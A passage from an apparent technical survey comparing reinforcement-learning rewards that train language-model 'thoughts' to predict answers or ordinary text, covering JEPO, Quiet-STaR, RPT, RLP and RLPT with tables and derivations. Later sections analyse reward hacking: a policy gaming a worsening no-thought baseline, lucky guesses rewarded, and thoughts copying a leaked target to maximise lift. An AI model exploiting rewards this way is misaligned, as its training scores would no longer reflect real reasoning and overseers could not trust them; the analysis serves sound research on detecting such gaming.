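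Hedging lowers accuracy when the model samples its answers at random according to its own probabilities. Qwen answered 25.8 percent of DeepScaleR problems correctly this way after log-probability training, compared with 36.8 percent after probability training and 38.6 percent after training with checked answers. This pattern matches the share-price example, where a model that believes the odds are 60/40 will choose the less likely option 40 percent of the time when it samples. The gap closes with greedy decoding, which always picks the more likely option.

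The researchers tested JEPO only with groups of four thoughts. Its success rate with sampled answers fell between those of the log-probability and probability rewards in all four cases. For Qwen on MATH, for example, it was 42.6 percent, compared with 36.4 for log-probability and 48.8 for probability. Averaging over many thoughts helped JEPO more than plain log-probability. For Llama on MATH, JEPO's average log-probability rose from −1.23 with one thought to −0.79 with 32, while the log-probability reward's rose only from −0.83 to −0.72. The probability reward gained more still, from −2.56 to −1.52, but ended far lower. JEPO's gain is what one would expect if each of its thoughts concentrates probability on one answer while the group as a whole spreads it over several. With greedy decoding, the researchers found no strong difference between JEPO and plain log-probability, and concluded that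 JEPO's extra complexity wasn't worthwhile in their setting.

Whole-answer probability failed on long answers. Before training, the Llama model gave the tokens of a proof an average log-probability of −1.29. At that rate, even a 100-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶, and the differences in probability between thoughts are too small to train on. Each cell in the table below gives the perplexity of the reference answer, then the average length of the thought in tokens. The length includes formatting, so a value of 5 means there was no thought.

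| Training | Llama, NuminaProof | Qwen, NuminaProof | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 / 474 | 3.27 / 226 | 3.85 / 134 | 4.04 / 84 |
| Fine-tuning, no thought | 3.04 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |
| Probability | 3.62 / 470 | 3.27 / 225 | 4.84 / 59 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.44 / 17 |
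| JEPO | 3.04 / 34 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.45 / 17 |

On proofs, probability training left both models almost exactly where they started. On Alpaca it made the Llama model worse.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues recommend log-probability as the only reward that performed well everywhere. But the average token probability came within 0.03 of it in perplexity on all four long-answer comparisons, so the failure on long answers comes from multiplying hundreds of probabilities together, not from omitting the logarithm. None of the rewards clearly beat fine-tuning, because the successful ones shortened the thoughts to almost nothing. That left ordinary training on the reference answers, which these methods carry out alongside the reward.

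### Why the thoughts shrink

Log-probability rewards also shortened the thoughts on short-answer problems at first, but the length then recovered. By the end of training, Qwen's thoughts on DeepScaleR averaged 533 tokens, up from 218 before training. Rewards based on checked answers or on probability caused no initial drop in length on the short-answer datasets. On long answers, log-probability rewards quickly shortened the thoughts to about ten tokens, and they stayed that short.

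Kwiatkowski and colleagues cannot fully explain why the thoughts got shorter early in training, but they measured one likely cause. Before training, they had the Llama model write 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 problems and compared the length of each thought with the log-probability of the correct answer after it. Among thoughts for the same problem, longer ones tended to give lower log-probabilities, both on MATH and on proofs. Group training compares thoughts for the same problem, so it would favour the shorter ones from the start. Pooling all the proof problems hid this effect and gave a slightly positive correlation. On MATH, the within-problem correlation was slightly positive when they used probability instead of log-probability, and the thoughts did not shrink in training with that reward.

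A model with little practice at answering after its own thoughts may predict an answer better directly after the question than after a thought. The researchers found this in their untrained models. It explains why training first removes the thoughts, but not why they later reappear only when answers are short.

The paper offers two possible explanations for that difference. One is that long thoughts may take longer to train, because a single reward has to cover hundreds of tokens and it is hard to tell which ones helped. Short thoughts would then look better early in training, and long ones would catch up later. But this doesn't explain why probability rewards caused no dip, and if it were right, forcing the thoughts to stay long should have helped.

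The other idea is that the model can reason inside its own network while it writes a long answer. A one-number answer is too short for that, so the model has to reason in the thought. The researchers suggest testing this with answers of intermediate length, but they didn't do so.

They did try three remedies:

- They strengthened a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model. The thoughts stayed longer, but the answers' log-probability got worse.
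- They subtracted reward for each token by which a thought fell short of a minimum, which they set between 100 and 500 tokens. They sized the penalty to offset roughly what the model had gained by shortening its thoughts. It also preserved length at the expense of prediction.
- They first trained the Llama model to predict proofs after thoughts it had already written, without training the thoughts themselves, and only then started reinforcement learning. The thoughts settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched fine-tuning.

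The length penalty failed, which suggests that the missing length wasn't valuable in itself. Tang and colleagues reported that JEPO overtook fine-tuning on long answers after roughly ten times as much training with larger batches. So the collapse may be specific to short training runs, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues didn't have the computing budget to check.

Wang and colleagues obtained different results with long answers. They trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 200,000 general instructions whose reference answers averaged 416 tokens. When the reward was the average token probability, thoughts became short and repetitive, as in the comparison above. With the geometric mean and the weighted sums, thoughts stayed long, and a language model judge rated their quality as stable or improving. With the best weighted sum, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.2 over nine benchmarks,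 compared with 46.0 for fine-tuning and 50.8 for the average token probability.

The two studies measured different things. A model can score higher on arithmetic tests without getting better at predicting the reference answers, and Wang and colleagues do not report overall perplexity. Their versions of the earlier methods also treat the no-thought baseline differently than the originals did.

### When the no-thought baseline matters

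In group training, subtracting the group's average removes the no-thought baseline from the update. Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't depend on groups. Let b be any number that is the same for every thought about a given context and target. Its average contribution to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi(Z \mid X)\big] = b \sum_Z \nabla \pi(Z \mid X) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

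The probabilities of all possible thoughts add up to 1, so pushing equally on every thought cannot raise them all and has no effect on average. Subtracting the baseline is an equal push of this kind, provided that the training program treats the baseline as fixed when it updates the model. This remains true when the rewards are divided by the group's spread, because subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the spread. The baseline also cancels in JEPO, because it shifts the scores of the full group and of the other thoughts by the same amount.

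It matters again once the program clips the reward. Native Reasoning Models subtracts the score of an empty thought and replaces every negative result with zero:

$$R'_k = \max\big(0,\; R(Z_k) - R(\varnothing)\big)$$

It then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. The four thoughts on the RLP project page all hurt prediction. Training without clipping makes the least harmful one more likely, but with clipping all four score zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If a model's thoughts hurt prediction at first, clipping would therefore remove some of the pressure towards shorter thoughts. It can't be the only reason thoughts stayed long in Wang and colleagues' experiments, because their version of the average-token-probability reward used the same clipping and the thoughts trained with it still collapsed.

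Dividing by the spread may also explain why the two studies disagree about long answers. In the same experiments, models rewarded with whole-answer probability did learn from long answers, and the largest model's average of 48.1 beat fine-tuning. If all the rewards in a group are tiny, dividing by their equally tiny spread restores them to a normal size, unless the computer has already rounded them to zero. Kwiatkowski and colleagues subtracted an average but did not divide by the spread. Neither study tested this explanation.

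RLPR also subtracts the no-thought score and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues found that removing both steps lowered performance from 55.4 to 52.7 percent on TheoremQA and from 56.5 to 54.1 percent on Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems. If the training compared thoughts for the same question, removing the subtraction alone could not have caused the drop, so removing the clipping is the more likely cause.

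RLPR then discards questions on which the rewards vary little between thoughts, using a threshold that moves with the average spread during training. The baseline would not affect this filter if the program measured the spread before clipping. After clipping, a question on which no thought beats the baseline has no spread, so RLPR discards it. Without the filter, scores fell to 52.5 and 55.1 percent.

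The baseline also becomes relevant again when a developer compares thoughts from different passages, for example to collect good ones for a model to imitate. Suppose an idle remark before "Paris" leaves the word's probability at 0.98, while a rough estimate before "408" raises the number's probability from 0.02 to 0.10. The idle remark ranks higher by log-probability (−0.02 against −2.30), but the estimate ranks higher by lift (1.61 against 0). The error is less serious in reinforcement learning that averages rewards over a mixed batch, because every thought before "Paris" gets the same undeserved bonus and the bonuses cancel over many samples. They still add noise to each update.

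A designer can also divide by the baseline instead of subtracting it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, do so in a neighbouring task, answering questions about long documents. Their reward scores the passages that the policy quotes from the document, not a thought that precedes a later target. A separate model with fixed parameters measures the average negative log-probability per token of a quoted passage s, first on its own, L(s), and then with the question x and document c in view, L(s | x, c). The reward is

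$$r = 1 - \frac{L(s \mid x, c)}{L(s)}$$

Each quotation has its own baseline, so the baselines don't cancel when quotations are compared. On LongBench v2, a test of long-document understanding, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 36.23 with this reward. With the plain difference L(s) − L(s | x, c), it scored 32.41, slightly below the 32.80 it reached with no reward for quotations. The paper attributes the lower score to the policy choosing wordy or obscure passages, which start with a high L(s) and so have more room to improve.

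Division creates a different problem when a passage is easy to predict. If L(s) is 0.1 and the document raises it to 0.5, the reward is −4. The same increase from 3.0 to 3.4 gives a reward of −0.13. Clipping the reward at −1 raised the LongBench v2 score from 36.23 to 36.98. This is weak evidence for clipping, because the unclipped model's score ranged from 35.79 to 37.77 when Yu and colleagues changed only the random seed used to generate its answers.

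The level at which the score is clipped matters more than whether it is clipped at all. Clipping at −1 still penalizes harmful quotations, but clipping at the no-thought baseline removes the penalty. In the share-price example, the blunt thought then gains whenever the price rose and loses nothing when it fell. Its average clipped gain in probability is 0.27, compared with 0.06 for the careful thought. Even with log-probability, which otherwise penalizes guessing, the blunt thought averages 0.39 and the careful one 0.11. The clipped score for equations has the same weakness.

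Even without clipping, dividing by the group's spread can undo the protection. In a group of one blunt and one careful thought, the division gives +1 to whichever scored better and −1 to the other, however large the gap was. The blunt thought scores better in 60 percent of reports, so it averages +0.2, although its log-probability is much worse on average. These figures come from arithmetic, not a training run. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured low perplexities for log-probability rewards, but they did not divide by the spread, so their results are not evidence that the protection survives it.

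## Training on ordinary text: Quiet-STaR, RPT and RLP

When Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewarded thoughts for predicting proofs and other long answers, the thoughts shrank to about ten tokens. Ordinary text is more like those answers than like a short answer such as "408". The main systems that train thoughts on ordinary text have them predict only a short stretch of it. Quiet-STaR (2024) scores a thought on how well it predicts the next few tokens, while Reinforcement Pre-Training, or RPT (June 2025), and RLP (October 2025) usually score it on only the next one.

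| | Quiet-STaR | RPT | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a thought goes | After every token | Before tokens that a small model finds hard to predict | Before one random token per document |
| What the program scores | Log-probability of the next few tokens | Whether the policy's stated prediction matches the text | Log-probability of the next token |
| What it compares the score with | Other thoughts at the same position | Other responses at the same position | A copy of the model that has no thought, then other thoughts |
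| What the update trains | The thoughts, and the prediction of the text | The thoughts and the stated predictions | The thoughts only |

### Quiet-STaR

Zelikman and colleagues developed Quiet-STaR from an older method, STaR, which trains a model on its own explanations that led to correct answers. Quiet-STaR uses the text that follows in place of the correct answer. They trained Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 256-token stretches of web pages. The model generates a thought after every token, and each thought is 8, 12 or 16 tokens long, depending on the run.

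Writing the thoughts one after another would be very slow, so the program writes them all in parallel. Each pass through the network adds one token to every thought. A mask lets a thought's tokens attend only to the text before the thought and the earlier part of the same thought. Two special tokens, whose meaning the model learns during training, mark where a thought starts and ends.

At first the thoughts make predictions worse, because the model has never seen text with such interruptions. Quiet-STaR therefore adds a mixing head, a small network that compares the model's internal state with and without the thought and outputs a weight. That weight sets how much the final prediction relies on the prediction made after the thought rather than the one made without it. This limits the damage from bad thoughts early in training, but it can also hide the benefit of good ones. If the weight is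 zero, even a thought that would have allowed a perfect prediction gets no reward.

Quiet-STaR scores a thought by the log-probability that the blended prediction gives to the next few real tokens. It uses several tokens because a thought should help with the meaning of what follows more than with the exact next word. It then subtracts the average score of the thoughts at that position and discards any negative result, so below-average thoughts receive no direct penalty. Zelikman and colleagues found that discarding negative results made training more stable, though they note that it may introduce some bias. The update also includes the ordinary loss for predicting text, so the model learns to use thoughts while it learns to write them.

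Quiet-STaR also tested a reward close to the lift, which subtracts the score obtained without a thought. This worked well, but comparing several thoughts with each other did better by about 0.5 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 3 points on CommonsenseQA (everyday multiple-choice questions). Scoring more than one token ahead added 0.3 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on CommonsenseQA. With 12-token thoughts, scoring more than two tokens ahead brought no further gain.

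After training on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on CommonsenseQA. Training on C4, a more general collection of web text, raised accuracy less, to 8.1 and 42.6 percent. The control was the same model trained on the same data without thoughts, but it used less computing power, because thoughts multiply the number of tokens that the network has to process. Zelikman and colleagues also plotted the scores against the number of calls to the network, which partly corrects for this difference.

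Zelikman and colleagues have only indirect evidence that the content of the thoughts mattered. Longer thoughts gave higher scores, but they also give the network more computation before each prediction. Filler tokens are a better control because they add computation without content. Zelikman and colleagues cite experiments by Goyal and colleagues in which such "pause" tokens raised the CommonsenseQA score only from 26.9 to 28.8 percent and lowered the GSM8K score. That comparison favours real thoughts, but Goyal and colleagues used a different model and fine-tuned it on the test tasks.

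When Zelikman and colleagues removed the mixing head and used only the prediction after the thought, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts, and its scores on other tasks did not improve.

Thoughts also made little difference to the prediction of most tokens. They helped mainly with a small number of hard ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. This is a practical problem for a method that writes a thought after every token, because most of those thoughts add computation for little benefit.

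### RPT

In RPT, the model writes thoughts only where the next token is hard to predict. To find these positions, Dong and colleagues ran a small model with 1.5 billion parameters over their training text and measured its entropy at each position. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. They discarded the low-entropy positions, where the small model was nearly sure of the next token, and trained on the rest.

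This filter removes easy tokens, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining tokens reasoning would help predict. Ten equally likely adjectives have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3, which is above the threshold of 1.5 that Dong and colleagues used for their hardest test tokens. A number that the small model hasn't calculated may have the same entropy, although reasoning could work out the number and would leave the adjective a guess.

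At each selected position, the policy receives the text so far and an instruction to reason about the next token and put its prediction in a box. It writes eight responses. A response gets a reward of 1 if the boxed text exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and ends where one of its tokens ends, and 0 otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, the context is "Electric force grows with charge" and the text continues "size and decreases with distance squared". The predictions "size" and "size and" both get 1, while "magnitude" gets 0. A longer prediction gets no more reward than a shorter one and is more likely to be wrong, so the reward gives no incentive to predict beyond the next token.

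RPT needs no scorer to assign probabilities because the program only compares two strings. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the others in its group and updates the model on both the thought and the boxed prediction. Dong and colleagues chose the string-comparison reward partly because they expected it to be harder to game. They state that Quiet-STaR's reward tends to be hacked by thoughts that repeat the target, but they present no experiment showing this.

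"Reinforcement Pre-Training" (RPT) started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length, and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. The table gives the percentage of tokens predicted correctly in 200 held-out samples.

| Model | Entropy above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without a thought | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
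| Original, after a thought | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After RPT, with a thought | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

The accuracy in the second row is very low for a capable reasoning model. Some of the failure comes from misunderstanding an unusual task, since the original model's accuracy was 3 percent with the prompt used in training and 6 percent with the best of seven prompts. *LoopRPT* (2026) reports a similar problem with Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy at predicting the next token fell sharply when it was asked to write out its reasoning.

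Most of RPT's improvement therefore comes from learning to do the task at all. It beats ordinary prediction by about 3 to 4 points, the gap between the first and third rows. Even that gap may not come from thinking, because the model in the first row was not trained on these mathematics texts. A fair comparison would use a model trained on the same data with ordinary prediction.

Dong and colleagues did train such a model, but they report its accuracy at solving problems instead of predicting tokens. It solved 10.7 percent of 200 test questions, compared with 51.2 percent for the original model and 56.3 percent for the RPT model. After further training on 256 problems with checkable answers, the three scored 13.0, 52.7 and 58.3 percent. The control and the RPT model were trained on the same data, but the paper does not report matching their computing power. The control is also unusually weak.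 Imitating short written solutions probably damaged the original model's tendency to reason at length, which would explain most of the 45-point gap between the control and the RPT model. The RPT model's gain of about 5 points over the original, or roughly ten questions, is a better measure of RPT's benefit.

On broader tests, the RPT model scored 71.1 percent on MMLU-Pro and 39.0 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The original model scored 68.9 and 36.1. These comparisons do not control for the extra data or computing power.

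Dong and colleagues counted keywords to see how the thoughts had changed. The RPT model used words that suggest forming a hypothesis, such as "probably", 161.8 percent more often than the original model. But the RPT model was predicting tokens while the original was solving problems, so the tasks alone could explain the difference. Neither this count nor the accuracy scores show that the predictions depended on the content of the thoughts.

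*LoopRPT* gives a reason for caution about this. It applies reinforcement pre-training to looped models, which run the same layers several times before each prediction instead of writing a thought. On the hardest tokens, the accuracy of a 2.6-billion-parameter model rose by 3.58 points, while the average number of loops fell from 3.51 to 2.28. Reinforcement pre-training can therefore improve prediction without any written reasoning, and by about as much as RPT did.

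### RLP

RLP, a method from NVIDIA that appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference, returns to log-probabilities and applies the lift to a single token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues train as follows:

1. The program picks a random token in a document as the target. The policy reads the text before it, with a prompt to think briefly about what comes next.
2. The policy writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each.
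3. The program computes each thought's lift, with the slowly updated copy supplying the no-thought baseline, and subtracts the group's average.
4. The policy gradient applies only to the tokens of the thoughts, with a limit on how far one step can change their probabilities.
5. The copy's parameters move a thousandth of the way towards the network's new parameters.

RLP's update treats the lift as a fixed number and includes no ordinary loss for predicting text. So unlike Quiet-STaR, RLP never directly trains the network to make better use of a thought. Its predictions can still change, because the same parameters produce both the thoughts and the predictions.

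RLP also doesn't filter for hard tokens. On an easy token, all 16 thoughts earn nearly the same lift, and because RLP doesn't divide by the group's spread, the update is small. Filtering would save computation, since the policy writes 16 thoughts even when none of them can help, but without it RLP doesn't need a second model to choose the tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the reward as available at every position in a text, but in their experiments they applied it to only one token per document to keep the computation manageable.

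The table compares RLP with several controls, using average scores across mathematics and science benchmarks. "Further training" means fine-tuning on worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning with checked answers. Both models received the same further training.

| Model and control | Control | RLP | Data | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, untouched | 30.32 | 36.03 | RLP had more | RLP had more |
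| Same, ordinary training on the same 1 billion tokens | 30.85 | 36.03 | Matched | RLP had more |
| Same, both after further training | 39.90 | 42.51 | Matched | RLP had more |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, ordinary training to 20 trillion tokens | 42.81 | 61.32 | Control had more | Control had more |
| Same, both after further training | 65.31 | 68.09 | Control had more | Control had more |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ordinary training on the same 170 million tokens | 35.01 | 43.36 | Matched | RLP had more |
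| Same, ordinary training on 6 billion tokens | 38.04 | 43.36 | Control had more | Roughly matched |

The often-quoted gain of 19 percent, shown in the first row, is a relative gain equal to 5.7 points. The averages in the first three rows mistakenly divide the sum of five mathematics scores by six. Correcting this gives 31.9 for the untouched model and 38.1 for RLP, which is still a gain of 19 percent.

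RLP's advantage over ordinary training on the same data comes mostly from the science tests. On mathematics, RLP led by only about one point. On science, it led by 7.7 points with greedy decoding, partly because ordinary training had made the model worse. That training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 50.08 to 41.95. The overall average also counts science twice, once for greedy answers and once for sampled ones.

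The last row is the strongest evidence that RLP's gain doesn't simply come from using more compute. Hatamizadeh and colleagues estimated that RLP on 170 million tokens used as much compute as ordinary training on about 6 billion, and RLP still led by 5.3 points. They say the estimate favors the control because it counts each generated token as if it were a trained one, which takes about three times as much compute. But RLP also trains on the thoughts it generates, so the two compute budgets are probably closer than the researchers suggest.

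The Nemotron result needs a different kind of caution because the control scored close to chance. The RLP model branched off at 19.8 trillion tokens and trained on another 250 million, while the control trained on the remaining 200 billion. The control had far more data and, by the paper's accounting, more computing power, but it scored 25.25 percent on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions on which random guessing would score 25. A score this low can mean that a model lacks the knowledge, or that it doesn't present its answers in the form the test expects.

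Results from an earlier version of the Nemotron model make the second explanation more plausible. After 4 trillion tokens of training, it scored 11.59 percent on MMLU, whose four-option questions would yield about 25 percent by guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. RLP raised its GSM8K score from 29.56 to 81.42 percent. Some of RLP's gain on these models may come from learning to write answers in a form that can be scored.

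Further training would teach this habit to any model, and it reduces the Nemotron gap from 18.5 points to 2.8. RLP still led on mathematics and on science with greedy decoding, but it trailed on science with sampled answers, scoring 64.83 against 66.86.

RLP also worked when training on very different kinds of text. After 200 training steps on any one of six collections, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored between 41.4 and 43.4, up from 34.2. The web collection consisted of question-and-answer pairs, so it resembled test questions more than most web pages do. Similar gains from such different texts could mean that the model learned a general skill, or that 200 steps on any text brought out a way of answering it already had. Training with randomly assigned rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

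Hatamizadeh and colleagues did not report a test that removes, shuffles or replaces the thoughts, but they varied the maximum length of a thought. With a limit of 64 tokens, the model scored 11.50, far below the untrained model's 34.03. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it scored 42.17. The short limit probably also taught the model to write too little in the tests, so this result is better evidence about length than about content.

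They also read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and judged them consistently good. One published example uses a news report about a school ornament competition, cut off at "The four winning classes will". According to the thought, the article is about contest logistics, the next words should give a detail such as what the winners receive, and the tone should stay neutral, as in news. This is sensible, but much of it describes the kind of text rather than the next word.

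Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with their own version of RPT on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On the same mathematics texts, RLP scored 43.35 and RPT 41.69, although RPT received rewards on more tokens. When they matched the computing power and the number of rewarded tokens, RLP scored 42.86 and RPT 35.68. RPT's mathematics average there was only 0.7 points above the base model's. A small base model may guess too few tokens correctly to learn much from an all-or-nothing reward. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a much larger model that could already reason, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better for such a model.

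### RLPT

In RLPT, which Tencent published in September 2025, a policy reasons and then writes the whole next sentence of a text (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*). In a second task, it fills in a missing sentence and can see the sentence after it, which may make the answer easier to infer. Another language model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the real text and 0 if not.

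At first, the prediction had to match exactly one sentence. This was too strict, because some sentences contained a single formula and others the solution to a whole subproblem. The final version accepts a prediction that matches the beginning of the next several sentences. This change led to longer responses and better results on mathematics.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, RLPT raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7 to 64.8 percent, and on AIME24, a competition mathematics test, from 20.6 to 27.2 percent. After training with checked answers, the model that had first gone through RLPT scored 29.9 percent on AIME24, compared with 27.6 without it. The model had already learned to follow instructions before RLPT, and Li and colleagues added selected question-and-answer data for the mathematics experiments. They did not compare RLPT with ordinary training on the same text, so the results do not control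 for data or computing power. That comparison matters because fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning in the separate study of next-chunk prediction.

### When the no-thought baseline gets worse

The lift is a difference between two log-probabilities, so it can grow without any improvement in the thoughts. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.5 after a thought and 0.2 without one. The lift is ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats. If training makes the model worse at predicting without a thought, so that 0.2 falls to 0.05, the lift rises to 2.30 nats. The model has become more dependent on the thought, although the probability after it is still 0.5.

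RLP could in principle cause this damage, because it never trains the model to predict text without a thought. The danger would be greatest if training adjusted the parameters to increase the lift directly, because making the no-thought prediction worse would also increase the lift. RLP prevents this by treating the lift as a fixed number and computing the baseline with a separate copy of the model.

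Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that the copy cannot get worse unless the model gets worse first, which the reward would penalize immediately. The argument has a gap, because the reward measures the model's predictions only after a thought. The model's predictions without a thought could get worse while those after a thought did not. The copy would then get worse too, and the reward would not penalize this.

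Subtracting the group average gives better protection because it cancels the baseline, so the policy gains nothing from a worse baseline. Training could still damage the baseline by accident.

This cancellation also casts doubt on a test of how fast the copy should follow the model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried four settings of τ, the share of its old parameters that the copy keeps at each step:

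| τ | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 38.82 |
| 0.995 | 39.21 |
| 0.999 | 39.54 |
| 0.9995 | 39.20 |

The paper concludes that τ = 0.999 is best. But according to its published formulas, τ changes only the baseline, which cancels, so it should have no effect on what the model learns. The differences between τ settings are more likely to be chance variation between runs. If so, gaps of up to about 0.7 points elsewhere in the paper may also be chance.

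The copy also updates too slowly to track the model in short runs. After 200 steps at τ = 0.999, the original parameters still make up 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82 percent, of the copy. The average lift then mainly measures how much the model has improved since the run began, including any improvement unrelated to thinking.

Training remained stable in all four runs, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues saw no sign that the model was gaming the baseline. They also report that perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fell from 5.83 to 4.48 after RLP. If the model predicted the text without thoughts, this is good evidence that the baseline did not deteriorate. But the paper credits the improvement to the generated thoughts, and perplexity measured with thoughts would not show whether the baseline had deteriorated. The formula therefore creates a risk of deterioration, but the RLP experiments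 do not show it happening.

The risk is greater in designs where the baseline doesn't cancel. If a developer keeps only thoughts with positive lift, or sets negative lifts to zero, a worse baseline lets weaker thoughts through. A simple safeguard is to compare how well the trained model and the original model predict new text without thoughts.

### When a lucky guess earns the full reward

RPT has no such baseline to deteriorate, but its all-or-nothing reward gives full credit for lucky guesses. In the earlier example, the author is about to write "striking", but ten adjectives fit equally well. A response that picks "striking" at random earns 1, the same as a response that calculates 17 × 24 correctly. Eight random guesses have a 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent, chance of including at least one right answer.

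The training algorithm can make such a success count for more. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one response out of eight is right, it receives +2.65 and the others −0.38 each, whereas if four are right, each of those four receives only +1. A rare success therefore strongly affects the update, whether it came from insight or luck.

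The update also reinforces everything in the successful response, including its mistakes and detours. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the model considers a second fraction, a backslash, a multiplication sign and a full stop before predicting "4". If that prediction was correct, the detours received the same credit as the step that led to the answer.

Lucky guesses mostly add noise, because two ways of thinking that guess equally well will earn the same average reward over many texts. Averaging out this noise takes a lot of compute, since each response can run to thousands of tokens. An exact-match reward also has a consistent bias. Like VeriFree's reward, it encourages the model to always make the most likely guess.

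RPT's design only partly limits the problem. It requires an exact match, so a vague or partly correct answer earns nothing, and comparing eight responses reduces the influence of any one guess. But the entropy filter works against this by removing predictable tokens and keeping arbitrary word choices. From step 500, Dong and colleagues also used dynamic sampling, which in its standard form skips groups whose responses are all right or all wrong, but keeps a group with one lucky guess.

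"Reinforcement Pre-Training" also tested other rewards, including one that gave partial credit for a wrong token based on the probability the model assigned to it. Performance was about the same, so the paper describes the method as fairly robust to the choice of reward. It does not report how many of the rewarded predictions were lucky guesses, and the harm from such guesses is only inferred from how the reward works.

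*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026), which presents a competing method, makes a related criticism of this whole family of rewards. It accepts that they can be an effective warm-up for later reinforcement learning, but calls the match with the next token a "pseudo-reward" because raw text contains no objective signal for verifying an answer. Its own method trains on reasoning problems with checkable answers, so it again faces the shortage of such problems that led researchers to ordinary text. The criticism also applies to RLP, although RLP's lift handles luck better because it penalizes blind guesses.

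## Copying and leaking the target

A lucky guess earns the full reward under RPT and can earn just as high a reward under the lift. You can't tell from a single score whether the policy calculated "408", guessed it, remembered it or saw it in the document. But over many texts, a policy with access to the target can earn more than one without it, and a short calculation shows how much more.

### The most a thought can earn

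No probability exceeds one, so log p(Y | X, Z) is never above zero. The lift therefore has an upper limit set by the no-thought baseline:

$$\text{lift} \le -\log p(Y \mid X)$$

If the no-thought probability of "408" is 0.02, the lift can be at most 3.91 nats. A thought that just states the target comes very close to this limit, because language models readily repeat text they have just read. If the scorer gives "408" a probability of 0.999 after "The answer is 408", the lift is 3.91 nats to two decimals, compared with 3.81 for the worked multiplication. In Ranard's toy sum, an exact forecast brought the scorer's average log-probability to −0.008 per token, which corresponds to a probability above 0.99.

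The copy's advantage of 0.10 nats is small, but a copy is also shorter and easier to write. If the policy can reliably produce the right number without working it out, training will slowly favour skipping the work.

The limit is higher for text to which the scorer assigns a low probability, so copying can gain the most reward on text that reasoning does least to predict. If the target is a ten-digit telephone number and the scorer gives each digit a probability of 0.1, the limit is 10 × ln 10, or 23 nats, about six times the limit for "408". Nobody can derive a telephone number from the sentence before it, so only a policy with some other access to the number can regularly get that reward.

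### When the policy cannot see the target

If the policy sees only the context, a thought can state the target only by predicting it. A single prediction can reach the full limit by luck, but the average lift over many texts has a lower maximum. This maximum follows from the divergence formula for the average lift, which takes a few steps to derive if the policy and scorer see the same context.

With q again the true distribution of continuations, the average lift for a given thought Z is

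$$\sum_Y q(Y)\big[\log p(Y \mid X, Z) - \log p(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The average log-probability that any predictor p earns splits into two parts:

$$\sum_Y q(Y)\log p(Y) = -H(q) - D(q \,\|\, p)$$

H(q) is the entropy of the real text, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, and the divergence D(q‖p) is the predictor's own error. The entropy is the same with and without the thought, so it cancels in the subtraction. Averaging over the thoughts that the policy writes then gives

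$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lift}] = D\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid X)\big) - \mathbb{E}_Z\, D\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid X, Z)\big)$$

A divergence is never negative, so the average lift cannot exceed the first term, the error in the scorer's no-thought prediction. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove an equivalent identity for RLP, where the upper bound is the error of the slowly updated copy.

In the share-price example, where the true odds are 60/40 and the scorer gives 50/50, the scorer's error is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.020 nats. The average reward for thoughts written without the target cannot exceed that.

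The ceiling is much higher when the context determines the target. Only one number correctly follows "17 × 24 =", so q puts all its probability on "408" and the scorer's error is the full 3.91 nats. An honest policy that always multiplied correctly could average nearly as much lift as one that copied the target. A large average lift is therefore suspicious only when the context doesn't determine the target.

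### When the target reaches the thought

The derivation used the same q for every thought. This is correct only if the thought and the target are independent given the context, meaning that the thought adds no information about which continuation is the real one. Hatamizadeh and colleagues state this condition in an appendix.

A leak breaks the condition. Suppose the policy can see the next word of each news report and writes it down. Among the reports where it writes "fell", the price fell every time, not 40 percent of the time. Each thought now has its own distribution of continuations, q_Z, and the no-thought prediction misses q_Z for two reasons. It had an error to begin with, and it lacks the information in the thought. The average lift becomes

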